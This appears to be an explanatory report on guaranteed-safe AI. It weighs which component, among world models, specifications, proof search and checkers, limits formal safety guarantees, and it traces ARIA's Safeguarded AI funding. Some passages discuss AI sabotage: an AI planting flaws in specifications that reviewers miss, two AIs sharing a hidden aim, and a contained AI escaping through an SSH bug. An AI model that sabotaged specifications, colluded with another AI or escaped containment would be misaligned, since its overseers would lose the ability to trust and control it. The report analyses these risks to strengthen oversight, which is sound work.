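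In a separate test, three AI auditors examined specifications that Claude had written without seeing the repair, and 56% passed. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was leaving part of the required behaviour unconstrained. Specification A for the batteries had the same kind of fault, since it limited the frequency but did not restrict unnecessary power cuts. Only about 13% were strict enough to exclude correct behaviour.

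This is the best evidence for Dickson's side, because the task is realistic and the same AI did much better with a correct specification than without one. The AI auditors' verdicts are not proofs, though, and Opus 4.8 is no longer the newest model. The contrast with CLEVER suggests that AI can specify a single function well but often misses requirements spread across a large program, and a power grid or a hospital has many more requirements than such a program.

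### From plain language to formal statements

Specifications usually begin in ordinary language, so AI also has to be good at *autoformalization*, which means turning informal statements into formal ones. This is hard to measure because a statement can have several faithful translations. For that reason, *Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses 227 statements from university textbooks without official Lean translations. Its developers marked 18 of the statements as false or missing context. A faithful translation of a false statement is also false, so a system that learned to produce only provable statements would mistranslate false statements.

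AI can also hide gaps and errors when it translates a whole proof. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) used prompts that ask for Lean code that compiles, and suggests that rewarding models for preserving gaps and errors may make them more faithful. An auditor would likewise want a formal safety specification to reveal any mistake in the engineer's rule rather than replace it with something plausible.

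Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a translation is faithful. The robustness study validated its judge with a second one, automatic checks and manual inspection, but still recommends more human labelling. *SemantEq* (2026) notes that some developers also train their systems on such a judge's verdicts, which again rewards whatever an imperfect test accepts. A failed proof can also be ambiguous. *FaithformBench* (2026), which includes four leading models' translations of single reasoning steps, warns that its results partly reflect the quirks of Lean's proof search.

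Translation between two formal languages is much easier to check. Serbanuta and colleagues had to convert all the VeriContest specifications into another format, and Claude wrote 239 of the conversions. Existing tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 converted specifications. An agent reviewed about half of the other 349 one by one and only a sample of the rest, without finding any errors. The main difficulty therefore seems to be working out what people mean, rather than writing formal statements.

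### World models written as programs

WorldCoder, a 2024 system, was Ammann's main example of AI that could already help with modelling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that WorldCoder has a language model write a Python program that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A second function calculates the reward for each action. The system compares the program's predictions with what actually happened and has the language model revise the program until the predictions are correct. It can then plan by running the program, without calling the language model again.

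A world model written as a program is better suited to human auditing than a neural one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, notes that people can inspect, replay and verify such a program separately from the AI that wrote it. *Code World Model* (2026) describes several successors, including one that writes probabilistic programs for settings where an agent sees only part of the state.

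The method works very well when the rules are known. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), AI turned the rules of Connect Four into a program and refined the program until it predicted every tested move correctly. A standard search algorithm using that program won 29 games to 1 against the same AI playing directly. All the experiments in the paper cost about $2.

Modelling is harder when the rules are unknown. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple video games that a player must work out without instructions. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote a model of each game, tested it against everything they had seen so far, simplified it, and used it to plan. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 15 of the 25 public games this way and the slightly older GPT-5.4 completed 8, so AI was getting better at modelling as its general ability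 improved. But replaying past observations checks a model only partially, and according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a complete verifier for a model of an initially unknown environment is generally unavailable.

The same problem appears in simulated physical tasks. Bai and Xiong (2026) found in *VisualPatchWorld* that when AI writes one program and repairs it to fit the data, the program often predicts the next step correctly but uses the wrong physical law. They instead had the AI propose a family of programs, fitted the constants to recorded data, and chose the program with the smallest errors on held-out recordings. Controllers using these models averaged 91.8% over four tasks, compared with 96.2% for controllers using the real simulator. For tasks involving contact between objects, they added AI-written physics code, but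 it helped only when the recordings contained the events it was meant to model. A grid model learned from years without a major fault would have the same weakness.

All these programs are meant to predict what will happen. Like the simulation that trained the table-tennis robot, they can be good enough for planning without being sound, but a guarantee needs a sound model.

AI has also contributed to models that proofs rely on. With expert guidance, it helped build the model of x86 programs, and in another project it found a mistake in the formal model of a RISC-V processor. These contributions, and the specifications AI derived from fuzz tests for 123 libraries, show that AI was already giving substantial help with software and processors by late 2026. That is enough to reject Dickson's prediction for those two areas, but Dickson was mainly concerned with viruses, human bodies and human minds,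 and none of these experiments tested AI on anything like them.

### Human review as the slow step

If an untrusted AI writes the world model and the specification, its mistakes enter the trusted base. Ammann's 2026 plan therefore aims to let a small team of people direct and audit a much larger number of AI agents. It proposes tools that translate between ordinary language, diagrams and formulas, point out hidden assumptions, and record where each choice came from. It leaves open how much people can gain from AI, because that depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is.

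Reading takes time even with good tools. The libsignal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours to read them, or more than six working weeks. Claude needed only 35 hours for all the VeriContest proofs, and making Claude faster would not shorten the reading.

Reviewers also miss mistakes. Human experts reviewed the VeriContest specifications, but automated tests then found 60 with incomplete postconditions, about 6% of the total. One was for a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 for both if the number is absent. The specification also accepted −9 and −8. Even a much lower error rate would be a problem for a long specification. If a specification has 50 rules, and each has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that reviewers miss, the chance of at least one such flaw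 is about 39%. The risk budget for the battery controller allowed only 0.1% for the whole specification.

AI can make review more thorough. In the CLEVER audit, two other AI systems examined the same specifications and, between them, flagged the human-written reference as at fault in 77 of the 81 problems where Claude's results had shown a flaw in the benchmark. They also flagged eight references that were sound according to the audit, mostly in cases involving an ambiguous description. This is promising for Ammann's plan, because people could concentrate on the disputed cases.

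Those flaws were honest mistakes, though, and sabotage is harder to find. A reviewer who carefully reads a random tenth of a specification will almost certainly find at least one of 100 randomly scattered errors, and will then look more closely. The same reviewer has a nine in ten chance of missing a single flaw planted by an AI. A second AI might find it, but people could not count on that if both systems had the same hidden aim.

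There is little direct evidence on how well people and AI do this work together. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026), seven people each formalized six mathematical problems, three with AI tools and three without. The tools raised the chance of a correct result by about 30 percentage points but had no clear effect on the time taken. The participant who relied most on AI had little experience with Lean and solved only one problem. The study predates the widespread use of AI agents and was too small to rule out a large effect on speed. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that people can audit formal work well if they could not have done much of it themselves.

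### A test that could settle the dispute

A better experiment would ask two teams of engineers, only one of them using AI, to write a world model and a safety specification for the same real system, such as a regional power grid. Both teams would submit their work before seeing any later data, and outside experts would then look for harms the specifications allow and events the models exclude. Past disasters would be poor tests because current AI systems were probably trained on accounts of them.

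The experiment should also measure how well human reviewers detect sabotage. The organisers could have an AI plant flaws in otherwise good models and specifications, then record how many the reviewers find and how long they take. This would need many planted flaws. If reviewers found all of 300 independent flaws, the organisers could conclude with 95% confidence only that reviewers miss fewer than about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require them to find all of about 3,000 flaws.

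Ammann's case would be much stronger if the AI-assisted team finished in a small fraction of the other team's time, including review, made at most as many serious mistakes, and found nearly all the planted flaws. If review used up most of the time saved, or if the models still failed on rare events, Dickson would be right about the part of the work that matters most. The result would apply only to systems like the one tested, so the organisers would have to repeat the experiment on a system such as a cell culture or a hospital ward before either side could extend its claim beyond engineering.

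## How much is gained if only well-understood domains can be modelled

Even if AI never becomes good enough at modelling to support a guarantee about a cell culture or a hospital ward, engineers could still prove properties of software and some machines. Supporters and critics of guaranteed-safe AI largely agree on this, and also that nobody can model a conversation or one person's behaviour well enough for a proof. They disagree about whether guarantees for software and machines alone would make advanced AI much safer.

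Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that the plan works best in scientifically well-understood domains that are not dominated by chaotic dynamics. In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly. If they double every day, an uncertainty of one millionth of the system's full range covers the whole range after 20 days. A sound model must then allow almost any outcome, so no useful guarantee can last that long. Ammann's examples of suitable domains are power grids, supply chains, and research and development, though the last is surprising because the purpose of research is to find out what nobody yet knows.

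### Feasible in one domain, important in another

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates switch domains partway through their argument. They cite closed, well-understood domains, excluding natural language, to show that guarantees are feasible, then cite the dangers of current or near-future AI in general to show that guarantees are important. They also present the plan as a complement to current safety practice while calling that practice irresponsible. Hatfield-Dodds concedes that these claims often come from different people.

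Ammann, however, argues that the plan is feasible in closed domains and important in open ones. The plan is meant for AI that could exploit human psychology, but it excludes problems that depend on individual behaviour. These positions are compatible only if nobody talks to the AI and engineers give it formally stated problems instead.

Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work such AI could do if it were restricted to tasks with formally verifiable solutions.

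### What share of work qualifies

Nobody in the discussion estimated the gain, and doing so would be hard because many jobs combine tasks that engineers can specify with tasks that involve dealing with people. Suppose engineers can specify 80% of all tasks, each job consists of ten tasks, and whether one task can be specified is independent of the others. Then only about 11% of jobs consist entirely of tasks that engineers can specify. The actual share would be somewhat higher, because similar tasks tend to occur together. For instance, almost everything the battery controller does is measurable.

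In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software can replace machine learning where machine learning works best. Some work would therefore still go to AI without guarantees, and somebody would have to deal with its risks. Competition makes this worse, since a company that limits itself to verified tools may lose business to one that doesn't.

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that AI built only as a tool will not stay a tool. A user can ask it for the best next action, written as robot commands, and a simple loop that repeats the question turns the tool into an agent. Omohundro replies that a gatekeeper would stand between the AI and the robot, which is a good answer only for robots that have one. Omohundro accepts that even small models running on phones may become capable of harm, and therefore wants infrastructure that hostile AI cannot subvert.

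Ammann responds to the worry about narrowness by arguing that many narrow applications add up. Each guarantee would cover one system, but the same tools and methods could produce guarantees for many. Suppose developing the tools takes 100 person-years and each application takes another 5. The average would be 15 person-years per application for ten applications and 6 for 100. It would never fall below 5, so the number of systems that can be covered depends mainly on how much new modelling and specification each application needs.

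Some of that work is reusable. A grid's world model and safety specification do not depend on which AI controls the batteries, so an operator that replaces the AI every year can keep both, as long as engineers update them when the grid changes. Ammann hopes that spreading the work over successive AIs will weaken the incentive to skip safety measures.

The share of work is a poor measure of the gain in safety, though. Operating the power grid takes very little of a country's labour, but most other work stops when the power fails. A few guarantees could therefore matter a great deal if they protected systems that most other work depends on.

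### Can proofs make software hard to attack?

Ammann expects guaranteed-safe AI to first become strategically important by securing critical infrastructure, from computer hardware to water supplies. A hostile AI, or a person using one, would then have fewer ways to cause large-scale harm, and society would be more stable while it dealt with increasingly capable systems.

The argument starts with software, where AI that finds bugs helps attackers as well as defenders, and an attacker needs only one bug that the defenders missed. If a program has 100 exploitable bugs and the defenders fix 95, an attacker with a 20% chance of finding each of the other five has a 67% chance of finding at least one. Proving that the program contains no bugs of a certain kind leaves the attacker none of that kind to find. Ammann suggests that verified software could end the contest between attackers and defenders.

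In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called the plan "vaporware" in a comment on Ammann's reply and asked for a demonstration project, even one that would mean losing a bet. Another commenter thought this was unfair, because the paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI was less than a year old and ARIA and others were already funding projects.

For software, the charge is now out of date. Besides the proofs for 123 open-source libraries, language models wrote all of Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptographic library. It includes every algorithm in pyca/cryptography, a widely used Python library, and runs on six families of processor. Its developers proved that the processor instructions carry out each specified algorithm and that their running time does not reveal secrets, a danger that seL4's original proof did not cover. Companies are also using verified cryptography in their products.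 Philipp notes that Apple found a defect while verifying two encryption and signature methods in its own library.

Verified software has also withstood skilled attackers. Boeing's helicopter survived six weeks of attacks that started inside its computers. Brookings' *Formal Methods as a Path Toward Better Cybersecurity* notes that this was unusual, because experienced hackers with privileged access almost always find a way in. The demonstrations are much weaker for a powerful AI controlling a physical system. The grid prototype TwinGridShield, for example, used a random source in place of the AI.

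Proofs are unlikely to end the contest, however, because an attacker can target a layer that the proof doesn't describe. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly reads certain memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip. Attackers have used it to extract encryption keys. A program proven correct can still fail this way, because the proof holds only if memory keeps what the program stores in it. Omohundro proposes extending the proofs to the hardware, with chips that provably behave as their digital design requires.

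Extending them no longer takes a large team. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist in formal methods used AI, through consumer subscriptions, to build a verified system in five weeks. The system extends from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, though the strength of verification varies between layers. The paper does not claim that other researchers could do the same. A proof about the chip's logic would still not rule out Rowhammer unless the model included the electrical effects between memory cells, so security depends on modelling here too.

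### From verified code to protected infrastructure

Operators also have to install the verified software. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* gives reasons why insecure systems stay in use. Old equipment must keep working with new equipment, including products from companies that have no reason to cooperate. Some systems need to run so continuously that, in the short term, stopping them for a repair is worse than letting attackers exploit them. The essay also mentions industrial control systems and the software of small banks and hospitals, whose suppliers lack proper incentives to secure it. Size is another obstacle. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* calls verifying projects of more than a million lines of code a high-risk aim and verifying small, widely used programs a safer one.

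Better proof search helps with verifying larger programs, but it doesn't change a supplier's incentives. The best-protected software could therefore well belong to organisations that already take security seriously, while a regional water company keeps its old controller.

Even if operators install verified software, an attacker can look for another way in. Suppose there are ten independent ways to attack a power company, all through its software, and each has a 10% chance of success. An attacker who tries them all has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If proofs eliminate eight of them, this falls to 19%. Now suppose one of the ten attacks is instead an AI deceiving an employee, which works half the time. Eliminating eight software attacks then lowers the attacker's overall chance of success only from 81% to 55%.

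The main weakness in the case for securing infrastructure is that a hostile AI could avoid the protected systems by persuading people, ordering materials from a careless supplier, or running on computers that no gatekeeper controls.

Securing a target and containing an AI also protect against different things. A verified grid controller resists attack from any AI, but it protects only the grid. A gatekeeper protects everything its AI might attack, but it has no effect on an AI that somebody else runs without one. Neither prevents a chatbot from persuading its users to cause harm. Ammann also excludes from the plan any AI that can discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, because it could act in ways that no world model includes.

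Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security but says it is "not really an AI safety agenda", later adding that it can be part of one. Other commenters see a closer link between security and AI safety. One imagines a company whose AI is reasonably well aligned and powerful enough to help slow down dangerous development elsewhere. A rival that stole a copy could use it to defeat that effort. The commenter thought leading AI companies were nowhere near secure enough to stop a determined government from stealing their models.

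Security also matters for *AI control*, the study of how to use an AI safely without assuming that it is aligned. *Beliefs about Formal Methods and AI Safety* quotes a control researcher whose "survival plan routes through SSH a lot". SSH is the standard program for secure remote login, and a bug in it could let a contained AI escape despite its overseers' plans. The essay still treats verified software as one imperfect layer of defence among several.

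Some of this protection is available now. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for data centres that protect AI models from the most capable governments, using strict internal partitions, one-way data links and formal methods. RAND considers the technology proven and recommends these centres for national security and emergency response. They would be much less convenient for an AI agent that must constantly exchange information with the internet, which is how many people want to use AI.

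These examples partly answer Hatfield-Dodds's complaint. A proof about software can reduce a danger from AI in the open world if the danger depends on breaking that software. The examples do not show that proofs can deal with dangerous AI in general.

### Guarantees between parties who distrust each other

Ammann also argues that guarantees can help rivals cooperate. Two companies or countries might agree to limit how much computation they use to train an AI. If each can prove that it kept to the limit, neither has to trust the other. Zero-knowledge proofs could let them do this without revealing their designs. Ammann argues that tests by outside experts are harder to rely on because the experts may need to share commercially or strategically sensitive information to convince anyone.

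A related problem is that customers cannot normally tell whether an answer came from the AI model they paid for or from a cheaper one the supplier secretly substituted. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which produces cryptographic proofs that a particular model generated a response. The supplier first commits to a model, then attaches a proof to each answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help check whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

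These guarantees avoid the hardest modelling problems because they are about computations rather than their effects on people, but they are easy to overrate. A proof that a certain model wrote an answer does not show that the answer or the model is safe. A proof that one group of computers stayed within a limit does not show that their owner has no other computers. A company that used 60% of the permitted computation at each of two sites would exceed the limit by 20%, and each site could still produce a valid certificate.

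Inspectors would therefore need a reliable list of the relevant computers and hardware whose operation counts they can trust. Both are demanding requirements, but chips and buildings are far easier to inspect than the effects of an AI's advice. Of the three benefits Ammann claims, this one depends least on progress in modelling open environments.

### The choice of domain decides which component binds

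Much of the dispute over the bottleneck comes from people thinking about different applications. The bottleneck differs considerably between a cryptographic library, a power grid and a chatbot.

| | Cryptographic library | Power grid | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Written descriptions of the processor's instructions | Well-understood physics, with bounds on demand based on records | No sound and useful model of how readers will react |
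| Safety specification | Published definitions of each algorithm | Measurable limits, plus disputed choices about who bears the risk | No agreed definition of a harmful answer |
| Proof search | Long proofs, which AI can now write | Possible for simple controllers, very hard for large neural networks | Nothing precise to prove |
| Main constraint | Formerly proof search, now errors in specifications and unverified code | World model, especially for rare events | Specification and world model together |

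Tegmark and Omohundro's view fits the library, while Dickson's fits the chatbot, where a better theorem prover is of little use until somebody supplies a model and a specification. The grid lies between these cases, because engineers understand its physics but struggle to show how it would behave after faults that have hardly ever happened.

The property to be proved matters as much as the system. A company's chatbot runs on software that often handles questions from many customers on the same processor, and a fault could show one customer's conversation to another. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project with researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL that aims to build such software with machine-checked proofs of correctness. Proving that customers' conversations stay separate requires a model of the software and the processor, but not of anyone's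 mind. Even with that proof, the chatbot could still give a customer harmful advice.

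## What each view would fund first, and what funders have done

Funders have to spend their budgets before anyone settles the dispute over the bottleneck. Each view suggests an order of work, and ARIA, the main public funder of guaranteed-safe AI, has changed its order once.

### Four orders of work

| Main constraint | Order of work | First grant | What can wait | Finding that would prove the order wrong |
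|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search | Provers, then certified controllers, then wider models | AI that finds certificates for neural controllers | New modelling languages | Certificates become cheap, but operators still get few guarantees |
| World model | Measurements, then models and monitors, then proofs | A tested model of one real system, such as a regional grid | Better general-purpose provers | Engineers with AI build sound models in weeks |
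| Specification | Agreement on limits, then audits, then models and proofs | Tools that expose gaps in a specification | Large proofs against unaudited specifications | Attackers who break certified systems rarely use a gap in the specification |
| Checker | Verified checkers, then their runtimes and hardware, then certificates | A checker verified down to the processor | Any use of proofs from an untrusted AI where a false one could do harm | Capable AI attacks checkers for months without success |

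On the first view, making proofs easier to produce makes everything else more useful. AI companies have already done this for proofs about software, so a new grant would do more if spent on proofs about physical systems. In a 2026 plan, Ammann accepts that a formula proving that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be out of reach, and favours training a second network as the certificate. On this view, work on modelling languages can wait, because engineers can already describe a grid with differential equations. If such certificates became easy to produce and grid operators still had hardly any certified controllers several years later, the bottleneck must have been something other than proof.

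A funder who thinks modelling is the constraint should begin with a system that is difficult but possible to model. Dalrymple's original plan lists useful criteria for choosing one. Scientists should already understand the system and be able to measure it, and small differences in its starting state should not make the predictions unreliable. The problem should come in several sizes, so that a team can progress from easy versions to hard ones, and operators should already have a method to compare the AI with. Ideally the only difficulty is that "there's just a lot of moving parts". A regional grid meets these criteria, while a human mind fails most of them. The grant would pay for measurements, a model, and outsiders to look for real events that the model excludes.

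If specification is the bottleneck, funders should first pay people who know what could go wrong and people who would be harmed by it. Ammann's plan includes tools to draw out knowledge that experts have never written down, and methods for groups to agree on acceptable risks when their preferences are only partly known. Proving can start later, because a large proof against a bad specification may have to be redone.

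Under the fourth view, people would wait to use certificates until they had verified the checker and everything it runs on. This view also gives a reason to be careful with another part of Ammann's plan. Developers built today's proof tools for people, and Ammann wants new ones that let many AI agents work in parallel, with a checker close to the AI that writes the proofs. The checker would save a lot of time by examining only what had changed, but the code that tracks changes could then let a false theorem through. A small independent checker could recheck the whole finished library, though this would use up some of the time saved.

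### What the critics would do with the money

If Dickson is right that AI's help with modelling will come too late, a funder should spend the money on safety work that needs no world model. Hatfield-Dodds would rather assess threats directly, and asked supporters for a working demonstration.

Funding a demonstration first can save a lot of money. Suppose a full programme costs £50 million and has a 20% chance of being worthwhile, and a £5 million demonstration would reliably show whether it is. Paying for the demonstration and continuing only if it succeeds costs £15 million on average, since the funder spends £5 million every time and another £50 million one time in five.

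A demonstration may need the tools that the full programme would build. A cheap demonstration without those tools could fail even if the approach is sound, and the funder would then give up too early. A success in an easy domain could also be misleading. Hatfield-Dodds's request is still reasonable, and Dalrymple accepted the same standard in the original plan, promising a demonstration in at least one narrow domain where AI would outperform existing operations and full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

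### The largest constraint may be a poor investment

There is a good argument for first funding the component that is delaying the guarantee. Suppose a guarantee for a grid needs a prover, expected in 2028, a specification, expected in 2030, and a world model, expected in 2033. A grant could bring any one of them forward by two years. Funding the world model would make the guarantee possible in 2031, while funding either of the others would leave the date at 2033.

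But the best choice also depends on what other people will do. Suppose a better prover would save 1,000 person-years of work, but there is a 95% chance that a company will build an equally good one at about the same time. The expected gain from funding it is then only 50 person-years. A shared modelling language might save 200 person-years, but if there is a 20% chance that anyone else will build it, the expected gain from funding it is 160.

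AI companies have strong reasons to improve proving, because it helps them sell coding tools and because a proof checker's exact results are useful for training. They have less reason to build a modelling language that their competitors can use for free. Ammann's plan compares its most ambitious goal with the relational model of 1970, which gave databases a common mathematical foundation and led to the query language SQL. Many companies profited from that foundation, but it would have been less useful if each had kept its own version.

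This argument can lead people to the same budget even if they disagree about whether a guarantee for a hospital ward is ten years away or impossible. Someone who thinks proof search is the bottleneck, but expects companies to deal with it, would spend public money on modelling languages, specification tools and checkers. Someone who thinks the bottleneck is modelling or specification would fund much the same things.

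The argument has limits. If AI also becomes good at modelling, companies may supply much of what a public modelling project would have produced. Checkers are less neglected than they were, since Lean's developers now distribute verified ones. Public money is hardest to replace where progress requires something other than intelligence, such as measurements of a real grid or an agreement about who should lose power first. Companies may also concentrate on proofs about mathematics and code, for which they have customers, and leave certificates for physical controllers to others.

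Funding work on a constraint is also a bad investment if nobody can relieve it, however much risk it causes. In the illustrative error budget for the battery controller, the world model contributes a risk of 1 in 100 and the specification 1 in 1,000. If £10 million could remove either 1% of the model's risk or half of the specification's, spending it on the model would reduce the total risk by 1 in 10,000, while spending it on the specification would reduce the total by 5 in 10,000. The specification would then be the better investment by a factor of five, even though the model contributes ten times as much risk.

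Dickson could therefore agree that modelling is the constraint and still refuse to fund it. Supporters can reply that nobody knows how much progress is possible until somebody tries, and that small grants are a cheap way to find out. ARIA's first call for theory projects took this approach. It offered up to £3.5 million in the first year for 10 to 16 awards, an average of roughly £220,000 to £350,000 each if it spent the full amount.

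### ARIA's original plan

ARIA gave Safeguarded AI £59 million and divided the programme into three technical areas. Each was meant to refute a particular reason for thinking guaranteed-safe AI would never work.

| Original area | Claim it set out to refute | Announced funding | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling, first called Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Up to £3.5m for theory in the first year; £14.2m for the platform and its interfaces | Gained the £18m from machine learning |
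| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification cannot compete economically | £18m for one non-profit organisation | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Applications | Nobody would use such AI | Nine teams in the first phase | Turned to cybersecurity, with £22m for eight projects |

Dalrymple planned to fund theory first, then early work on applications, then machine learning, and finally the software platform and its interfaces. Applications originally came last, but Dalrymple moved them up after feedback that the programme needed to understand its users' needs early. Proof search was therefore never the first thing to be funded, even though the whole plan relied on it.

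ARIA lists 22 theory projects, 15 active and 7 closed. Their common goal is a language in which people, and later AI, can write world models, specifications and certificates. Several projects deal with systems that are partly random and partly unknown, and one studies supermartingales, the probabilistic certificates used for the battery controller.

ARIA's *Funding opportunities* offered developers £14.2 million to turn this theory into working software. The call was expected to support three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice, *ARIA*. Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, reports that Safeguarded AI has also supported a lot of work on Automerge, software that lets people edit separate copies of shared data and combine the changes. Ammann's plan needs something similar so that many AI agents can work on a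 library of proofs without waiting for one another.

The machine-learning area covered much more than proof search. A later revision of Dalrymple's plan gave it four objectives: AI that helps experts write world models, AI that reasons consistently about those models, AI that verifies whether a plan is safe, and methods for training controllers that the verifier can certify. One organisation would do all this in secret, because the results could help people misuse AI. According to ARIA's archive of calls, the first phase would pay up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, and the winner would receive £18 million, about 31% of the programme's budget.

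For applications, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine research teams working on safety guarantees for critical systems. According to a notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, an estimated two to four groups would go on to a second phase with significant funding.

### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area

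ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains the decision. Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. The programme had planned to pay for specialised AI that could use its tools, but Dalrymple now expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of the same abilities soon.

Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer that the selection would more likely than not end without a winner, because a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable. Shortly before applications closed, the officer suggested stopping the selection immediately. Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive.

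ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling and widened the tools' purpose from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware as well. Dalrymple argued that free tools could also influence what the companies do. A company could train its next model on tasks such as verifying a firewall, and the better model would then make the tools more useful.

This applies the argument from what companies will do anyway to a real budget. It shows that Dalrymple expected rapid progress in AI and thought public money would achieve more elsewhere, but not that Dalrymple considered proof search solved or modelling the bottleneck. The cancelled area included AI for world modelling, so the same forecast applied to both. If the cancellation is evidence against proof search being the bottleneck, it is equally evidence against modelling being the bottleneck.

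A budget decision also can't settle who is right. It reflects a forecast by people who already believed in the approach, and later events have confirmed only part of that forecast. Within a year, commercial models became very good at proving properties of software. They also helped to model processors, but nobody has used them to produce a sound model of a national grid or to certify a large neural network that controls one.

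### The turn to cybersecurity

ARIA then also cancelled the planned second phase for physical systems in the applications area, according to its programme page. The nine existing teams can finish their projects, and a few may receive extensions. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains, which is the kind of groundwork that people who hold the second view would fund first.

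The reasons for this change had little to do with any component. Dalrymple had hoped to convince the world that AI behind gatekeepers could make humanity safe from hostile AI in under 15 years, while providing more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. In a simple game-theoretic model, rivals who believed this would rationally agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. By May 2026, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, thought such an agreement was unlikely in time. ARIA also says events had disproved the hypothesis that companies might keep dangerous AI off the open market. The programme therefore turned from restricting powerful AI to making society harder to attack.

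Cybersecurity suited this aim because the need was urgent and results come quickly. World models are also easiest to get there. ARIA does not give the difficulty of modelling physical systems as a reason for leaving them, but Dalrymple did say that feedback is much faster in information technology, which a critic could fairly regard as a partial concession.

ARIA offered £20 million in its call for proposals of 20 May 2026. It sought three to six teams to build and verify security software, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent team to attack it, at £2 million to £3 million. The teams work in eight-week cycles. The builders spend six weeks on a component and its proof, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and in the last week everyone reviews the results and chooses a new target. Short cycles let the teams attempt harder targets as AI improves.

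ARIA's budget shows that computation has become a major part of the cost of proving. ARIA expects a typical team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computation. Eight cycles fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so computation could cost up to £1.6 million, around half of a team's grant. Nearly all the cost of the original seL4 proof was expert labour.

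ARIA pays for attackers because a proof can miss errors in the specification and the rest of the trusted base. Possible targets include the proof checkers. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann says their soundness matters more as AI writes more proofs. Ammann also says that AI is getting good at finding proofs, but that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system remains "genuinely hard". The director of the largest programme in the field therefore accepts much of the third view and is spending some of the budget accordingly.

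By November 2026, ARIA had chosen eight projects and raised the total to £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A later notice, also from Innovate UK Business Connect, invited more teams to apply by 31 October.

ARIA estimates that 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers. Even perfect proofs about software would leave the other 60% to 70%, which supports the critics' point that much of the danger lies outside the systems that engineers can model. The work may still be worthwhile, because ARIA puts the value of preventing the first group of attacks at a trillion pounds a year or more.

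The attackers' reports could provide better evidence about the assurance bottleneck than past audits. Each report must describe the attempted attacks and include a way to reproduce any that succeed. If ARIA sorted the successful attacks by cause, it could see whether they came from the specification, the model of the machine, the checker or unverified code. The same attackers would examine every system with similar effort, which was not true of the earlier studies. The results would still apply only to software and hardware.

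ARIA has only partly met Hatfield-Dodds's request for a demonstration, because the demonstrations it is paying for are now in cybersecurity rather than the control of physical systems. Ammann's plan keeps energy grids and medical devices as later goals, with a possible further funding call in 2027. The programme ends in December 2027, which would leave little time to get a certified controller working on a real grid.

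### Where other money is going

Private investors are already funding AI that proves properties of software. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* describes &Truth, a company founded in early 2026 by the computer scientists Clark Barrett and Ilya Sergey and the former investment executive Chris Hsu. Its $70 million seed round is in the same range as ARIA's budget for the whole of Safeguarded AI. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports a $2.2 million investment in a London company whose AI searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

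These investments suggest ARIA was right not to pay for proof search itself. Recipients of an £18 million public grant would have had to compete for researchers with companies that can raise several times as much. However, two funding rounds are weak evidence about what investors neglect, and either company may eventually build specification tools because its customers need them.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre instead supports a single component that many systems can share. With its help, the verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof in August that seL4 on 64-bit ARM processors prevents one program from learning another's information without authorisation. This came 16 months after Proofcraft finished the proof that programs can't tamper with one another's data. That is slow compared with ARIA's eight-week cycles, but the result is useful on any of the four views,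 because a gatekeeper has to run on a system that isolates the gatekeeper from the AI.

The precedent for ARIA's approach is DARPA's HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017 and also paired teams who built verified software with people who attacked it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The main difference is that ARIA expects AI to do most of the proving, so its teams can attempt larger systems with far fewer specialists.

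ARIA also has a separate programme, Scaling Trust, that funds guarantees between parties who don't trust each other. It gave Kleppmann's new centre an initial £2.4 million to study how one AI agent can prove a claim to another without revealing commercial secrets. For example, a supplier's agent might prove that a factory made a component by an agreed process. Kleppmann acknowledges that cryptography can only prove relationships between numbers. Someone still has to make sure the numbers describe what happened in the factory, which a better prover cannot do.
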